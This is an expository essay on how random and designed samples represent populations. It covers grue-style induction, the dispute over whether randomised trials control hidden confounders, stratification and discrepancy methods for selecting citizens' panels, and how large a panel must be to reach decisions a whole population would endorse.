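This diagnosis assumes that emeralds are green, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. Goodman pointed out that "green" can also be defined in terms of "grue". An object is bleen if it is blue and examined before the date, or green and not examined before then. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define a green object as one that is grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. If all emeralds were grue, the jeweller's sample would be unrepresentative for "green" instead. We can't tell whether all emeralds are green or all are grue by counting samples.

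A random sample of all emeralds would help distinguish "green" from "grue", but nobody can draw emeralds from the future. If half of all emeralds will come to light only after the date, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 500 of those, and each would be either green or grue but not both. Campbell and Franklin report a similar complaint by Indurkhya, that an inference about ravens from 8000 BC to AD 12,000 would need a sample spread over the whole period. Campbell and Franklin reply that there is no reason, prior to experience, to think that a sample clustered in time is unrepresentative. That reply supports "grue" as well as it supports "green".

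### A restricted family, and what justifies it

Learning theory avoids the problem by limiting the features in advance. The philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni brought Vapnik and Chervonenkis's work into this debate in *Reliable Reasoning* (2007). They consider a reasoner who starts with a family of rules, such as rules for telling from a bird's features whether it is a raven, and picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the observed cases. If the family's VC dimension is finite and the sample is random and large enough, that rule probably does nearly as well on new cases as the best rule in the family. Harman and Kulkarni stress that a family's VC dimension can differ from its number of adjustable constants. For example, the family of sine curves with one adjustable frequency has an infinite VC dimension.

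On this view, step 4 is incomplete until someone specifies the family of features. A sample of 1,000 emeralds is enough for a short list of colours, but not for a list with one grue-like colour for every set of 1,000 emeralds that a jeweller might have examined. The union bound over that list gives a sample size of about 1.1 million, which is more than the whole population of 100,000.

But the size of a family can't be the whole answer to Goodman. A family that contains only "grue" is as small as one that contains only "green", and the theorem applies equally to both. Goodman's own solution was that "green" is better entrenched, because people have used it in many successful predictions and have never used "grue". A sceptic will answer that this track record is more evidence from the past.

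Another challenge comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert made well known in the 1990s. Averaged over every way the unobserved cases could turn out, all learning methods do equally well on them, as in the raven population with coin tosses. Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald argued in 2021 that the theorems leave learning theory intact, because its guarantees are relative to a family of rules, which is an input to the method alongside the data. The method does about as well as the best rule in the family, and the user needs separate grounds for believing that this rule is any good. Sterkenburg has since defended a limited preference for simple families on the same basis. A family of lower VC dimension gives a better guarantee from the same data, but the guarantee is of little use if all the family's rules are poor.

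Learning theory answers part of Hume's question by explaining why a random sample can support a conclusion about unobserved cases, given a family of features. It leaves open the choice of family, which still rests on what people already believe about the subject.

### Worrall's argument about randomised trials

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers divide patients by lot into two arms, give the treatment to one arm, and compare the outcomes. A confounder is some other influence on the outcome that is more common in one arm than in the other, such as age or the severity of the illness. Many supporters of trials have claimed that randomising controls for all confounders, known and unknown. The philosopher John Worrall attacked this claim in 2002, and his argument has four steps:

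1. Randomising makes a large imbalance on any one factor unlikely.
2. Indefinitely many factors might influence the outcome, and researchers don't know most of them.
3. For all anyone knows, then, there is probably a large imbalance on some factor.
4. So randomising gives researchers no good reason to credit the treatment with a difference in outcomes.

Worrall proposed instead to match the arms of a trial on the factors researchers know about. He wrote that tossing a coin after that does "no further epistemic good".

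Steps 1 to 3 are sound, and the dispute is about step 4. The first three steps distinguish a guarantee for each feature from a guarantee for all features at once. Fuller (2019), in *The Confounding Question of Confounding Causes in Randomized Trials*, accepts them and calculates that if each of 14 independent causes has a 95 percent chance of being balanced, the chance that all 14 are balanced is 49 percent. Fuller thinks 14 is probably too few, since dozens of genes contribute to most outcomes that health researchers study.

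### One weighted sum

Larroulet Philippi (2022), in *There Is Cause to Randomize*, writes each patient's outcome as the effect of the treatment plus a sum over all other factors, each multiplied by the strength of its influence. If we subtract the average outcome in one arm from the average in the other, we get

difference in outcome = effect of the treatment + difference in the weighted sum of the other factors

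The second term contains everything that could mislead the researchers. It can be close to zero even when many of its factors are unbalanced.

For example, a trial has 400 patients, 200 in each arm, and measures a symptom score with a standard deviation of 10 points. The treatment has no effect. The scores depend only on hidden causes. Each cause is present in half the patients, independently of the others, and adds the same number of points. A cause counts as balanced if its shares in the two arms differ by less than about 10 percentage points, which happens about 95 percent of the time.

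| Number of hidden causes | Points that each cause adds | Chance that every cause is balanced | Standard deviation of the difference between the arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 95% | 1 point |
| 14 | 5.3 | 49% | 1 point |
| 100 | 2 | 0.6% | 1 point |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | less than 1 in 10^22 | 1 point |

With 1,000 causes, about 50 are out of balance, and the worst differs between the arms by about 17 percentage points. That imbalance shifts the average score by about a tenth of a point. Some imbalances favour one arm and some the other, so most cancel. Worrall's step 3 is true in the last row, but the comparison between the arms is as reliable as it was with one cause.

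The causes get weaker down the table because the spread of the scores is fixed. This is the statistician Stephen Senn's first reply to Worrall. In *Indefinite irrelevance*, he compares the worry about endless confounders to the mistake of thinking that ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … must be infinite because it has infinitely many terms. All the factors together can't explain more variation than the outcome has, so the more factors there are, the less each one matters on average. In the comments on his *Randomization, ratios and rationality*, Senn gives the example of an asthma trial with 300 patients. He supposes that 30,000 genes influence how much air a patient can breathe out in one second. This volume lies between about 500 and 5,000 millilitres, which tightly limits the genes' joint effect.

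Maziarz, in *Randomized experiments and causal inference*, reaches the same conclusion in other terms. Randomising balances the summed influence of all confounders "in the statistical sense", meaning that a large difference in the sum is unlikely and researchers can calculate how unlikely. They can measure the relevant spread before the trial starts, for example by recording blood sugar in a group of diabetes patients. In the example above, they can work out, without naming any confounders, that the trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 2.8 points at the usual 5 percent significance level. Maziarz also suggests that the sum varies less as the number of confounders grows, which is wrong as a general rule. If the strength of each cause stays the same, four times as many independent causes double the standard deviation of the sum. The conclusion depends on Senn's point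 that the spread of the outcome limits the sum.

Causes don't always simply add up. Fuller describes an imaginary study in which people develop a certain protein only if they have both its precursor and the enzyme that converts the precursor into it. In each arm, half the people have the precursor and half have the enzyme, so both causes are balanced. In the treated arm, the people with the precursor also have the enzyme, so half the arm develops the protein. In the other arm, nobody has both, so nobody develops it, even though the treatment had no effect. Balance on every cause is therefore not sufficient for a sound conclusion, and a second imaginary study shows that it isn't necessary either. The arms need similar shares of people who have at least one complete set of causes, and having such a set is a single feature. More generally, the feature that must be balanced is the outcome each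 patient would have had without the treatment. The guarantee for one feature is enough for that, whether or not the causes interact.

### The allowance in the analysis

Senn's second reply is that the standard analysis of a trial already assumes that hidden factors are out of balance. Researchers judge a difference between the arms against the variation among patients within each arm, and hidden factors increase both. If these factors are strong, patients in the same arm differ widely, and the confidence interval for the treatment effect is wide.

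Senn (2012), in *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials*, illustrates this with a trial of a drug for bed-wetting. Each of 29 patients took the drug for 14 days and a placebo for another 14, and they averaged 2.17 more dry nights on the drug. Because each patient served as their own comparison, their genes and life history were the same on both sides. An analysis that uses this fact gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.91 to 3.43 nights. When Senn analysed the same numbers as if they came from two separate groups of patients, the interval widened to 0.24 to 4.10. The extra width allows for thousands of differences between the two groups that did not exist in this trial. Senn concludes that if researchers knew the hidden factors were balanced, the usual analysis of a trial with two separate groups would be wrong.

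### What Worrall's defenders can still say

The interval describes how the procedure performs over many possible allocations, but Worrall was concerned with the one allocation that a trial actually makes. If a treatment is useless, 5 percent of trials will still produce a 95 percent interval that excludes zero, and the data from such a trial may not reveal the error. Senn accepts this and compares the situation to a bet on two dice. The chance that they total 10 is 1/12. Once someone sees that the first die shows a 2, the chance is zero. Until then, 1/12 is right, even if the first die has already landed. By the same reasoning, researchers must adjust for the factors they have measured and may rely on randomization for the others.

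Small trials with strong causes remain a problem. Maziarz repeats an example by the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, in which a coin toss decides which of two heart patients gets a drug. One patient is certain to die and the other is certain to survive. With only two patients, this difference can't average out, so the coin toss determines the result. The variation within each arm can't reveal the problem, because each arm has only one patient.

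A defender can also argue that other methods of allocation would work as well as a lottery. Peter Urbach, whose work Worrall drew on, proposed that researchers could allocate patients by any method they have no reason to suspect, such as the side on which patients part their hair. Larroulet Philippi answers that a method can be biased in ways researchers don't suspect. A researcher from Boston who allocated people in India by letters in their surnames might not know that surnames are related to caste. Economists made this kind of mistake in 1991, when Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger treated people's quarter of birth as unrelated to other influences on their wages. About two decades later, Kasey Buckles and Daniel Hungerman showed that it was related to some of them. A lottery excludes such systematic connections even when researchers don't know about them, while with other methods researchers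 can exclude only the connections they know about.

Worrall's argument refutes the claim that randomising makes the arms alike in every respect, but it doesn't show that a large randomised trial gives no good reason to credit the treatment. The argument was also aimed at practical advice, since a well-known handbook of evidence-based medicine, which Maziarz quotes, advised doctors to stop reading a study if it wasn't randomised.

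### Balancing the known factors

Neither side objects to balancing the factors that researchers know. Senn sums up the advice of Ronald Fisher, who introduced randomised experiments, as "balance what you can and randomise what you can't". Researchers group patients by centre or by stage of disease and randomise within each group. In the example with 400 patients, if the known factors account for half the variance of the score, balancing them reduces the standard deviation of the difference between the arms from 1 point to 0.71, as much as doubling the number of patients would. In practice, patients usually join a trial one at a time as they fall ill, so researchers can't match them all in advance. According to Maziarz, most trials balance only one or two factors, and virtually none more than eight. Researchers can adjust for the others afterwards, and Senn puts the expected loss from randomising,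 compared with perfect balance, at about one patient for each factor in the analysis.

In *Why Experimental Balance Is Still a Reason to Randomize*, Martinez and Teira (2024) argue that the two sides have meant different things by "balance". Worrall's sense goes back to John Stuart Mill, who wanted the groups to be alike in every circumstance except the one under test. Fisher wanted to measure the influence of whatever remained uncontrolled. In a third sense, from recent work in economics, an allocation is balanced if it gives the most accurate estimate of the treatment's effect.

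That third sense seems to leave no place for chance. The economist Maximilian Kasy showed that a researcher with definite beliefs about the relevant factors can find an allocation that is at least as good, by those beliefs, as a random one. But other researchers may hold different beliefs, and Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues proved that any fixed allocation would leave some possible sceptic unconvinced, while randomising satisfies a divided audience with a small loss of accuracy. Martinez and Teira conclude that randomising is justified above all when experts disagree about which factors matter. Angus Deaton and Nancy Cartwright argue that science cannot accumulate if researchers ignore prior knowledge by default. Balancing the known factors before randomising answers much of their objection.

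### Why a panel is different

The same argument, that hidden features don't matter one by one, works for a random panel when the panel is asked a single question on which every adult had a settled opinion before the draw. Support for the proposal is then one feature, however many hidden causes it has, and support in a sample of 738 people is probably within 5 points of support among all adults.

The defence fails once the members do more than report settled opinions. A patient's trade or religion matters in a drug trial only if it affects the outcome that the trial measures. In a panel, discussion can make any feature of a member relevant. A fisherman's experience may be irrelevant to a debate on schools but important in one on harbours. The features have different weights for each question, so a panel has to balance many weighted sums, while a trial has to balance one.

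How much harder this is depends on who chooses the questions. If an outsider lists them without knowing the members, the union bound covers the whole list. If the members choose their own topics and draft their own proposals, the weights depend on whom the lottery picked. The trial with 1,000 hidden causes illustrates the risk. Which causes raise the score was fixed before the researchers divided the patients, and the standard deviation of the difference between the arms was 1 point. A critic who could look at the arms first, and then decide whether each cause raises or lowers the score, could make all the imbalances add up in the same direction, for a difference of about 25 points. A panel's agenda is unlikely to be that hostile, but the guarantee for a single sum no longer applies to it.

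A trial also compares two groups from the same pool of patients, so it can measure an effect in that pool even if the patients are unlike the rest of the country. Fuller notes that applying the result to other people requires further assumptions. A panel has no second group, and its average is used to estimate the country's. Researchers also report a trial's uncertainty, and others can repeat the trial. According to Maziarz, the US Food and Drug Administration requires two positive late-stage trials before it approves a drug. A panel usually votes once, and a narrow majority settles the recommendation even when the margin is well within the sampling error.

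## Choosing a sample to match known features

A plain lottery for 100 seats is often off by several seats on a feature, whether that feature is known or hidden. Population registers often record features such as sex, age and region for everybody before the draw. Organisers who use these records can remove most of the error on the recorded features, and some of the error on hidden features correlated with them. How much error this adds on all other features depends on the method.

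### Stratification

Stratification means dividing the population into disjoint parts, called strata, and drawing a fixed number of members from each by lot. Benadè and colleagues give the example of a panel of 20 drawn from 500 women and 500 men, with ten seats for each group. Half the population also holds an opinion that nobody has recorded. The expected number of panel members who hold it is ten, with or without stratification.

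Suppose that 90 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men hold the opinion. In a plain lottery, the number of seats that go to people who hold it has a standard deviation of 2.2, and in about 26 percent of draws it is off from its expected value by three or more. Stratifying by gender reduces the standard deviation to 1.3 and the share of such draws to about 6 percent. If the opinion is equally common among women and men, stratifying raises the variance by only a tenth of one percent, from 4.905 to 4.910.

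The general rule is easiest to prove if we let a stratum have a fractional number of seats and let the lottery pick the same person twice. Let wᵢ be the share of the population in stratum i, pᵢ the group's share of that stratum and p its share of the whole population. A plain lottery gives the group's seats a variance of kp(1 − p). Stratum i has kwᵢ seats and contributes kwᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Since p is the average of the pᵢ with weights wᵢ, subtracting the stratified variance from the plain one leaves

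k × (the sum over all strata of wᵢ(pᵢ − p)²)

The reduction in variance is never negative, so stratifying can't increase the variance. It is zero when the group has the same share in every stratum. In the example, pᵢ − p is 0.4 for women and −0.4 for men, so the variance falls by 20 × 0.16 = 3.2, from 5 to 1.8. If every stratum lies entirely inside or entirely outside the group, the variance falls to zero.

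Hoeffding's inequality also holds for stratified samples if each stratum gets a whole number of seats in proportion to its size. The same proof works because draws in different strata are independent and every value lies between 0 and 1. The sample sizes from the union bound therefore also apply to stratified panels.

### Rounding the seats

In practice, a stratum's proportional share of seats is rarely a whole number, and careless rounding can undo the gain from stratifying. Suppose everybody in half of the strata holds an opinion and nobody in the other half does. The draws within strata then add no variance, and the rounding alone determines how many seats the opinion gets. If many strata on one side are rounded up and many on the other are rounded down, the result can be far worse than a plain lottery.

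Benadè and colleagues avoid this with a method they call block rounding. Suppose a population of 1,000 has strata of 420 and 580 people, whose proportional shares of the 20 seats are 8.4 and 11.6. The organisers line everybody up, one stratum after the other, and cut the line into 20 blocks of 50, each with one seat. The first eight blocks lie in the first stratum. The ninth contains 20 people from the first stratum and 30 from the second, so its seat goes to the first stratum with probability 0.4. A separate lottery then fills each stratum's seats, and everybody still has a 20 in 1,000 chance of being chosen.

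Suppose every stratum is entitled to at least one seat. With block rounding, the variance of any group's seats is then at most (n − 1)/(n − k) times its variance in a plain lottery, where n is the population and k is the number of seats. This holds even for groups nobody has thought of. For Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, the factor is about 1.00003. No smaller factor holds in general, because some populations attain this one exactly. Rounding can also cancel part of the gain from stratifying, but at most a fraction 1/α of it if every stratum is entitled to at least α seats.

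### Why no fair lottery is best for every group

If a method gives everybody the same chance of a seat, k/n, the variance of a group's seats depends only on how often the method seats two of the group's members together. Every panel of k people contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the chances of all pairs add up to k(k − 1)/2 under every such method. A method that seats some pairs together less often must therefore seat others together more often.

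Benadè and colleagues conclude that no method has a lower variance than another for every group. If one method has a lower variance for some group, it must seat some pair of people together more often, and it has a higher variance for the group made up of that pair. In the example with 20 seats, stratifying by gender makes any two women less likely to serve together, and makes any woman and man more likely to.

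No method has a better worst case than the plain lottery. Averaged over all groups of a given size, the variance is the same under every method. The plain lottery gives every group of that size this average variance, so any other method must do at least as badly on at least one of them. Other methods can tie with it. For example, with six people and three seats, a lottery over ten suitably chosen trios gives every group the same variance as a lottery over all twenty possible trios.

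Stratification can therefore reduce the error on a hidden feature only if the feature is related to something the organisers know.

### A test on survey data

Benadè and colleagues measured how strong that relation is in the General Social Survey, which asks American adults about their lives and opinions. They treated 1,714 respondents from 2014 and 1,956 from 2016 as two populations and considered panels of 50. They expressed each gain as an equivalent panel size, the size a plain lottery would need to represent the group as accurately.

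They first built 250 random stratifications for each year by splitting the respondents on 14 background features in random order. The average equivalent size was 51.5 seats in 2014 and 54.0 in 2016, although a few outliers raised the 2016 average. Most stratifications gained about one seat. The smallest equivalent size was above 49.7, while the theorem guarantees only about 48.6.

One of the authors, who had not seen the data, then acted as an organiser. For each year, they received every respondent's background features and five attitudes, and divided the respondents into strata by hand. These strata were then tested on five other attitudes from each year. They reduced the variance for all ten, and for at least four of them the gain was worth more than four seats. An automatic clustering method came second, and stratifying by gender and race slightly increased the variance for one attitude.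 Clustering lost more to rounding than the manual strata did, because the author had placed similar strata next to each other in the line.

The gains depended on how much opinion differed between strata. Without rounding, the hand-made strata would have cut the variance by 14.9 percent for views on whether the government should reduce income inequality, and by 3.7 percent for views on spending on parks, which varied little between strata. Adapting the strata to a question known in advance did not reliably help. It gained about one seat on help for the sick and lost slightly on tax.

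Adding four seats to a panel of 50 reduces the standard deviation by only about 4 percent. At the Irish assembly's roughly €10,000 per member, those seats would cost about €40,000, while stratifying costs almost nothing. The test used strata chosen by one person and assumed that everybody drawn takes part, whereas organisers of real panels select volunteers under quotas.

### Keeping half of the population

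The gains can be much larger for the recorded features themselves. A random sample needs 738 people to match a country's whole age distribution within 5 points. Twenty people are enough if the organisers divide the population by age into 20 equal blocks and draw one person from each, because any age threshold splits at most one block. One person from each of 20 equally populated regions gives exactly the right share for every union of regions, although unions of regions were the worst case for random samples.

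When features cut across one another, there may be no such convenient strata. Discrepancy theory, the study of how evenly a collection can be divided in two, offers another way to choose the sample. Suppose the organisers want to match M features, each with values between 0 and 1. They pair people up arbitrarily and keep one person from each pair, with a sign of +1 for keeping the first person and −1 for keeping the second. They look for signs that make each feature's total almost the same for the people kept as for the people dropped.

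Bansal and Nikolov (2026), in *Discrepancy Theory*, describe a method from linear algebra that finds such signs:

1. Start every pair's sign at 0, halfway between the two choices. All M differences between the totals are then 0.
2. While more than M signs are undecided, there are more unknowns than equations, so the undecided signs can move without changing any of the M differences. Move them until one reaches +1 or −1, and fix it there.
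3. When at most M signs are undecided, round each to the nearer of +1 and −1. This moves each sign by at most 1, and two people differ by at most 1 on any feature, so no difference ends up larger than M.

In a population of n people, the kept half is then within M/n of the population on every feature. The organisers can keep halving, and the errors add up. Each halving adds twice the error of the one before, so if they stop at k people, the total error is less than M/k. For M = 10 features and an error of 0.01, a sample of 1,000 people is enough, which they can reach by halving a population of 4,096,000 twelve times.

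When the list is short, applying the same idea directly to the selection chances works even better. Everybody starts with a chance of k/n. The organisers shift these chances, without changing the number of seats or any feature's total, until at most M + 1 people have a chance other than 0 or 1. They give the remaining seats to the people in this group with the highest chances. This last step changes each feature's total by at most about (M + 1)/4, so 273 people are enough for 10 features at an error of 0.01.

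| Features and error | Random sample (δ = 0.05) | Repeated halving | Shifting the chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 features, 0.05 | 1,199 | 200 | 55 |
| 10 features, 0.01 | 29,958 | 1,000 | 273 |
| 1,000 features, 0.05 | 2,120 | 20,000 | 5,005 |
| 1,000 features, 0.01 | 52,984 | 100,000 | 25,025 |

The sample sizes in the random column come from the union bound. For ten unrelated features that each split the population in half, the true requirement at an error of 0.01 is closer to 19,600. The designed samples need a size proportional to 1/ε instead of 1/ε², so they are smaller when the tolerated error is small. But their size grows in proportion to M, while the size of a random sample grows with the logarithm of M. Joel Spencer improved the halving method for long lists in 1985 by proving that M features can be balanced to within a constant times √M. With this result, repeated halving needs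 on the order of √M/ε people, as long as the final sample is larger than M.

Halving keeps the panel representative only on the listed features. If the organisers toss a coin at each step to decide which half to keep, everybody has the same chance of selection. But twelve coin tosses can produce only 4,096 panels, and all of them may be far from representative on a feature that isn't listed, as in the lottery that seats either 100 women or 100 men.

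### Sparse lists and the Komlós conjecture

A long list is easier to balance if each person belongs to only a few of its groups. József Beck and Tibor Fiala proved in 1981 that if nobody belongs to more than t groups, one can divide the population so that no group's two parts differ by more than 2t − 1 people, however many groups there are. Their proof uses the same movement of undecided signs, one for each person, but holds a group's sum of signs fixed only while the group has more than t undecided members. There are fewer of these groups than undecided people, so the movement can continue. Once a group has at most t undecided members, later changes shift its sum by less than 2t.

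Beck and Fiala conjectured that the true bound is of order √t. In the early 1980s, János Komlós made a stronger conjecture: for any collection of vectors of length at most 1, each vector can be given a plus or minus sign so that every coordinate of the sum stays below a fixed constant C in absolute value, regardless of how many vectors and coordinates there are. According to *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (Hollom, 2026), Spencer's 1985 bound grew with the logarithm of the number of coordinates. Wojciech Banaszczyk reduced this to the square root of the logarithm, which remained the best bound for 27 years, until Nikhil Bansal and Haotian Jiang reduced it to roughly the fourth root of the logarithm.

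In September 2026, Guo, Fang and Lu published a proof of the full Komlós conjecture, found by an AI system called Odin, with a constant of about 7.52. *Tighter bounds on Komlós discrepancy* (Akbas and Sra, 2026) lowered the constant to less than 6.9013. No constant below about 2.41 can work. *An elementary proof of the Komlós conjecture* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) gave a simpler argument with a constant of 36.

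The proof by Akbas and Sra works backwards from the requirement that the sum end inside a cube of half-width C. Before the last vector, the sum must be at a point from which adding or subtracting that vector leads into the cube. The set of such points may not be convex, so the proof keeps only a convex part of it and repeats the step for the previous vector. The hard part is showing that these sets never become empty. The starting point, zero, then lies in the first set, and following the sets forwards gives a sign for each vector.

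Suppose a register sorts everybody in ten ways, such as by municipality, occupation and year of birth, with many thousands of groups in all. Each person belongs to ten groups, so two paired people differ on at most 20 groups, and the vector of their differences has length at most √20, or 4.47. By the theorem, some choice of signs balances every group to within 6.9013 × 4.47, or 30.9 people. Repeated halving then gives a sample of 3,087 people that is within 1 point of the register on every group. A random sample needs about 9,600 people for a single group that makes up half the population.

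The theorem guarantees that such a sample exists, but finding it is harder. Akbas and Sra give an efficient method with a constant of 37.54, which would raise the sample size to 16,789. The method's running time grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of vectors, and they say its steps are too small for practical use.

Researchers might also want the groups to stay balanced at every moment of a trial that patients join one by one, but no method can always keep the imbalance below a constant that is independent of the number of features. Hollom presents a proof by Kintali that this fails for some sequences of vectors, even if the signs are chosen knowing the whole sequence. For any choice of signs, the imbalance at some point reaches the order of the square root of the logarithm of the number of features.

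### Smaller samples for infinite families

Repeated halving also gives smaller samples than random sampling for infinite families of finite VC dimension. Mustafa and Varadarajan report that if the number of subsets a family cuts out of m people grows no faster than m^d, for a fixed d above 1, then some sample of size on the order of 1/ε^(2 − 2/(d+1)) matches every group's share of the population to within ε. By Sauer's lemma, d can be the VC dimension, though a smaller exponent sometimes works. For example, points systems on q numerical attributes have VC dimension q + 1, but the number of subsets they cut out grows only like m^q.

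| Family | Order of the designed sample | Value at ε = 0.01, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| Age bands | 1/ε | 100 |
| Points systems, 2 attributes | 1/ε^(4/3) | 464 |
| Points systems, 20 attributes | 1/ε^(40/21) | 6,449 |
| Any of these, random sample | 1/ε² | 10,000 |

The advantage shrinks as the number of attributes grows. Families of features defined by a separate range for each attribute need smaller samples. For ranges of two attributes, such as age and income together, Bansal and Nikolov prove that a sample of order log^1.5(1/ε)/ε is enough.

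Csikós and Mustafa (2022), in *Algorithms for Discrepancy, Matchings and Approximations*, give a simple way to find good halves. They pair people who belong to mostly the same groups and toss a coin for each pair to decide who stays. Only the pairs that a group splits add to its error. To find the pairs, the algorithm gives more weight to groups that have already split a pair, and less weight to pairs that heavily weighted groups would split. *A Greedy Algorithm for Low-Crossing Partitions for General Set Systems* (2025) extends the idea from pairs to larger parts, with one person drawn at random from each. In its experiments, these samples did better than random ones, and two of the algorithms came close to the best possible error rate.

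The coin flips also limit the error on hidden features. Each pair is a stratum of two people, and the errors from successive halvings are uncorrelated, so their variances add. For any feature, the standard deviation of the final error is therefore at most 1/√(2k), about 1.4 times the largest value it can have in a plain lottery.

A random sample may need only a few changes to become a good designed one. Smirnov and Vershynin (2026), in *Random sets are close to low-discrepancy sets*, consider groups defined by an upper limit on each of several attributes. They prove that replacing an average of 1 percent of a random sample can reduce its largest error from the order of 1/√k to 1/k, times a power of log k. Replacing 1 percent of the members changes the sample average of any hidden feature by at most 1 point, so most of the protection that random selection gives remains. The result gives a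 rate but not its constant. With two attributes the power of the logarithm is four, so even with a constant of 1, the formula would improve on random sampling only for samples of more than 10^16.

### A dial between balance and robustness

Researchers who divide patients between two arms of a trial face the same choice, which Worrall and Senn also disagreed about. Balancing known features makes the patients' assignments depend on one another, which can increase the error from hidden features. The statistician C. F. Jeff Wu proved in 1981 that full randomisation has the smallest worst-case error, much as the plain lottery does for panels.

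*Balancing covariates in randomized experiments with the Gram–Schmidt Walk design* (Harshaw, Sävje and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that lets researchers choose any point between full randomisation and the greatest possible balance. The design uses an algorithm by Bansal, Dadush, Garg and Lovett. Every patient starts at 0, and the two arms are +1 and −1. At each step, the algorithm selects one undecided patient and works out how the others would have to move to offset that patient's effect on the feature totals as closely as possible. It then moves all the undecided patients forwards or backwards along this direction until one reaches +1 or −1. It picks forwards or backwards at random, with odds that leave everybody's expected position unchanged, so each patient has an equal chance of either arm.

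Harshaw and colleagues control the amount of randomness by giving each patient an artificial feature that no other patient has. No assignment can balance such a feature, so the more weight φ it gets, the less the algorithm can balance the real features, and the closer the result is to independent coin tosses. At φ = 1 the design is fully random. At lower values of φ, the worst-case variance of the error is at most 1/φ times its value under full randomisation.

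Suppose a trial has 400 patients and ten known yes/no features, unrelated to one another, each present in half the patients. The table gives upper limits on the standard deviation of the difference between the arms, in percentage points, for one known feature and for a hidden feature unrelated to any of the ten. The last column gives the share of a hidden feature's variation that the known features must explain to guarantee that the design does at least as well as full randomisation.

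| φ | Known feature | Unrelated hidden feature | Share that known features must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | – |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 7.1 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 15.8 | 90% |

Most of the gain in balance comes from lowering the dial slightly below 1. Moving it from 1 to 0.9 more than halves the imbalance on the known features and raises the limit for unrelated hidden features by only about 5 percent. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the imbalance on the known features by 0.3 points and more than doubles the limit for the hidden ones. Researchers who expect their known features to predict the outcome well can choose a lower setting, and others should stay close to 1.

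Harshaw and colleagues prove that no other design with the same robustness can have much better balance across all the features. A common alternative, redrawing the whole assignment until it looks balanced, takes a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number of features. Harshaw and colleagues' design runs in polynomial time. Their confidence intervals for it are valid at any sample size, but can be much too wide when the design is set mainly for balance. The design also works with unequal chances of assignment, so the organisers of a panel could use it to give every adult the same k/n chance of a seat.

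## Panels that decide for a population: how large they must be

A citizens' assembly has to make a recommendation, so its organisers want it to reach the decision the whole country would have reached, as well as to have the right share of women. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) takes this aim from the political scientist James Fishkin, who argues that a panel's decision should approximate what would emerge if everybody deliberated. The results on matching many features apply here if we treat people's opinion of each option as a feature.

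### From matching features to good decisions

Suppose a panel has to choose one of 30 plans for a harbour. Each plan x has a cost to each person i, between 0 for a plan that suits them perfectly and 1 for the worst possible plan. "The cost of plan x to person i" is then a feature, and there are 30 such features. Let S(x) be the average cost of plan x in the population and P(x) its average cost on the panel. Let x̂ be the plan with the lowest average cost for the panel, and x* the plan with the lowest average cost for the population. If the panel is ε-representative of all 30 features, then

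- S(x̂) ≤ P(x̂) + ε, because the panel is within ε of the population on x̂,
- P(x̂) ≤ P(x*), because the panel found x̂ at least as good as x*,
- P(x*) ≤ S(x*) + ε, because the panel is within ε of the population on x*.

Together these give S(x̂) ≤ S(x*) + 2ε, so the panel's choice costs the average person at most 2ε more than the best plan. We call the difference S(x̂) − S(x*) the excess cost.

The first line needs a simultaneous guarantee because x̂ depends on who was drawn. The argument also works if the members draft their own plan, as long as the guarantee covers that plan.

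For 30 features, an error of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the union bound requires 355 people, and the excess cost is then at most 0.2. Comparing each plan directly with x* requires slightly fewer people. The panel can pick a plan with an excess cost above 2ε only if its members like that plan at least as much as x* on average, while the population prefers x* by more than 2ε. The difference between two costs lies between −1 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of this to exp(−2kε²) for each of the 29 other plans. With the same δ, 319 people are then enough to keep the excess cost to at most 0.2.

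With only two plans, the same calculation limits the excess cost for a panel of 100 to 0.24. If each person favours one plan, assigning it a cost of 0 and the other a cost of 1, the panel has at most a 5 percent chance of backing the less popular plan once the majority exceeds 62 percent. The normal approximation lowers that threshold to about 58 percent.

The panel doesn't have to find its own best plan. If the average cost of its choice to the members is at most ρ times the lowest possible, plus τ, the same three steps give S(x̂) ≤ ρS(x*) + τ + (1 + ρ)ε. The same ρ and τ therefore bound the plan's inefficiency for the population, apart from the added error (1 + ρ)ε.

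### Moving earth from one distribution to another

Brustle and colleagues use a stronger definition of a representative panel, which compares whole distributions. The population's values of a feature can be represented as piles of earth along a ruler from 0 to 1, with a total weight of 1, and the panel's values as a second set of piles with the same total weight. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one set into the other, where work is the sum of each load's weight times the distance it travels. In symbols, it is the smallest possible sum of γ(x, y) × |x − y|, where γ(x, y) is the weight moved from x to y. A panel is ε-representative in this sense if the distance is at most ε.

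For example, suppose five people have the values 0, ½, ½, ½ and 1. A panel of the two people at 0 and 1 has the same average as the population, ½, so it is perfect by the definition based on averages. But turning the population's distribution into the panel's requires moving a weight of 0.3 from the middle to each end, over a distance of ½, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.6 × ½ = 0.3. A panel of two people from the middle has a distance of 0.2.

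For a yes/no feature, the Wasserstein distance is the difference between the panel's share of yeses and the population's, so the two definitions agree. For other features, a panel that is ε-representative in the Wasserstein sense also has an average within ε of the population's, because ε of work can't shift the average by more than ε.

The main theorem has the same form as the union bound. For ℓ features with values between 0 and 1, a uniform lottery produces a panel that is ε-representative of all of them with probability at least 1 − δ if its size is of order

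(log ℓ + log(1/δ))/ε²

The proof has two steps. First, the expected distance for one feature is at most ε/2 once the panel size is of order 1/ε². Second, replacing one member changes the distance by at most 1/k, so the distance rarely strays far from its expected value. The probability that it exceeds that value by ε/2 or more is at most exp(−kε²/16). Setting this equal to δ/ℓ gives

k = 16 ln(ℓ/δ)/ε²

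For 30 features, an error of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this means a panel of 10,235 people, about 29 times the 355 needed for averages.

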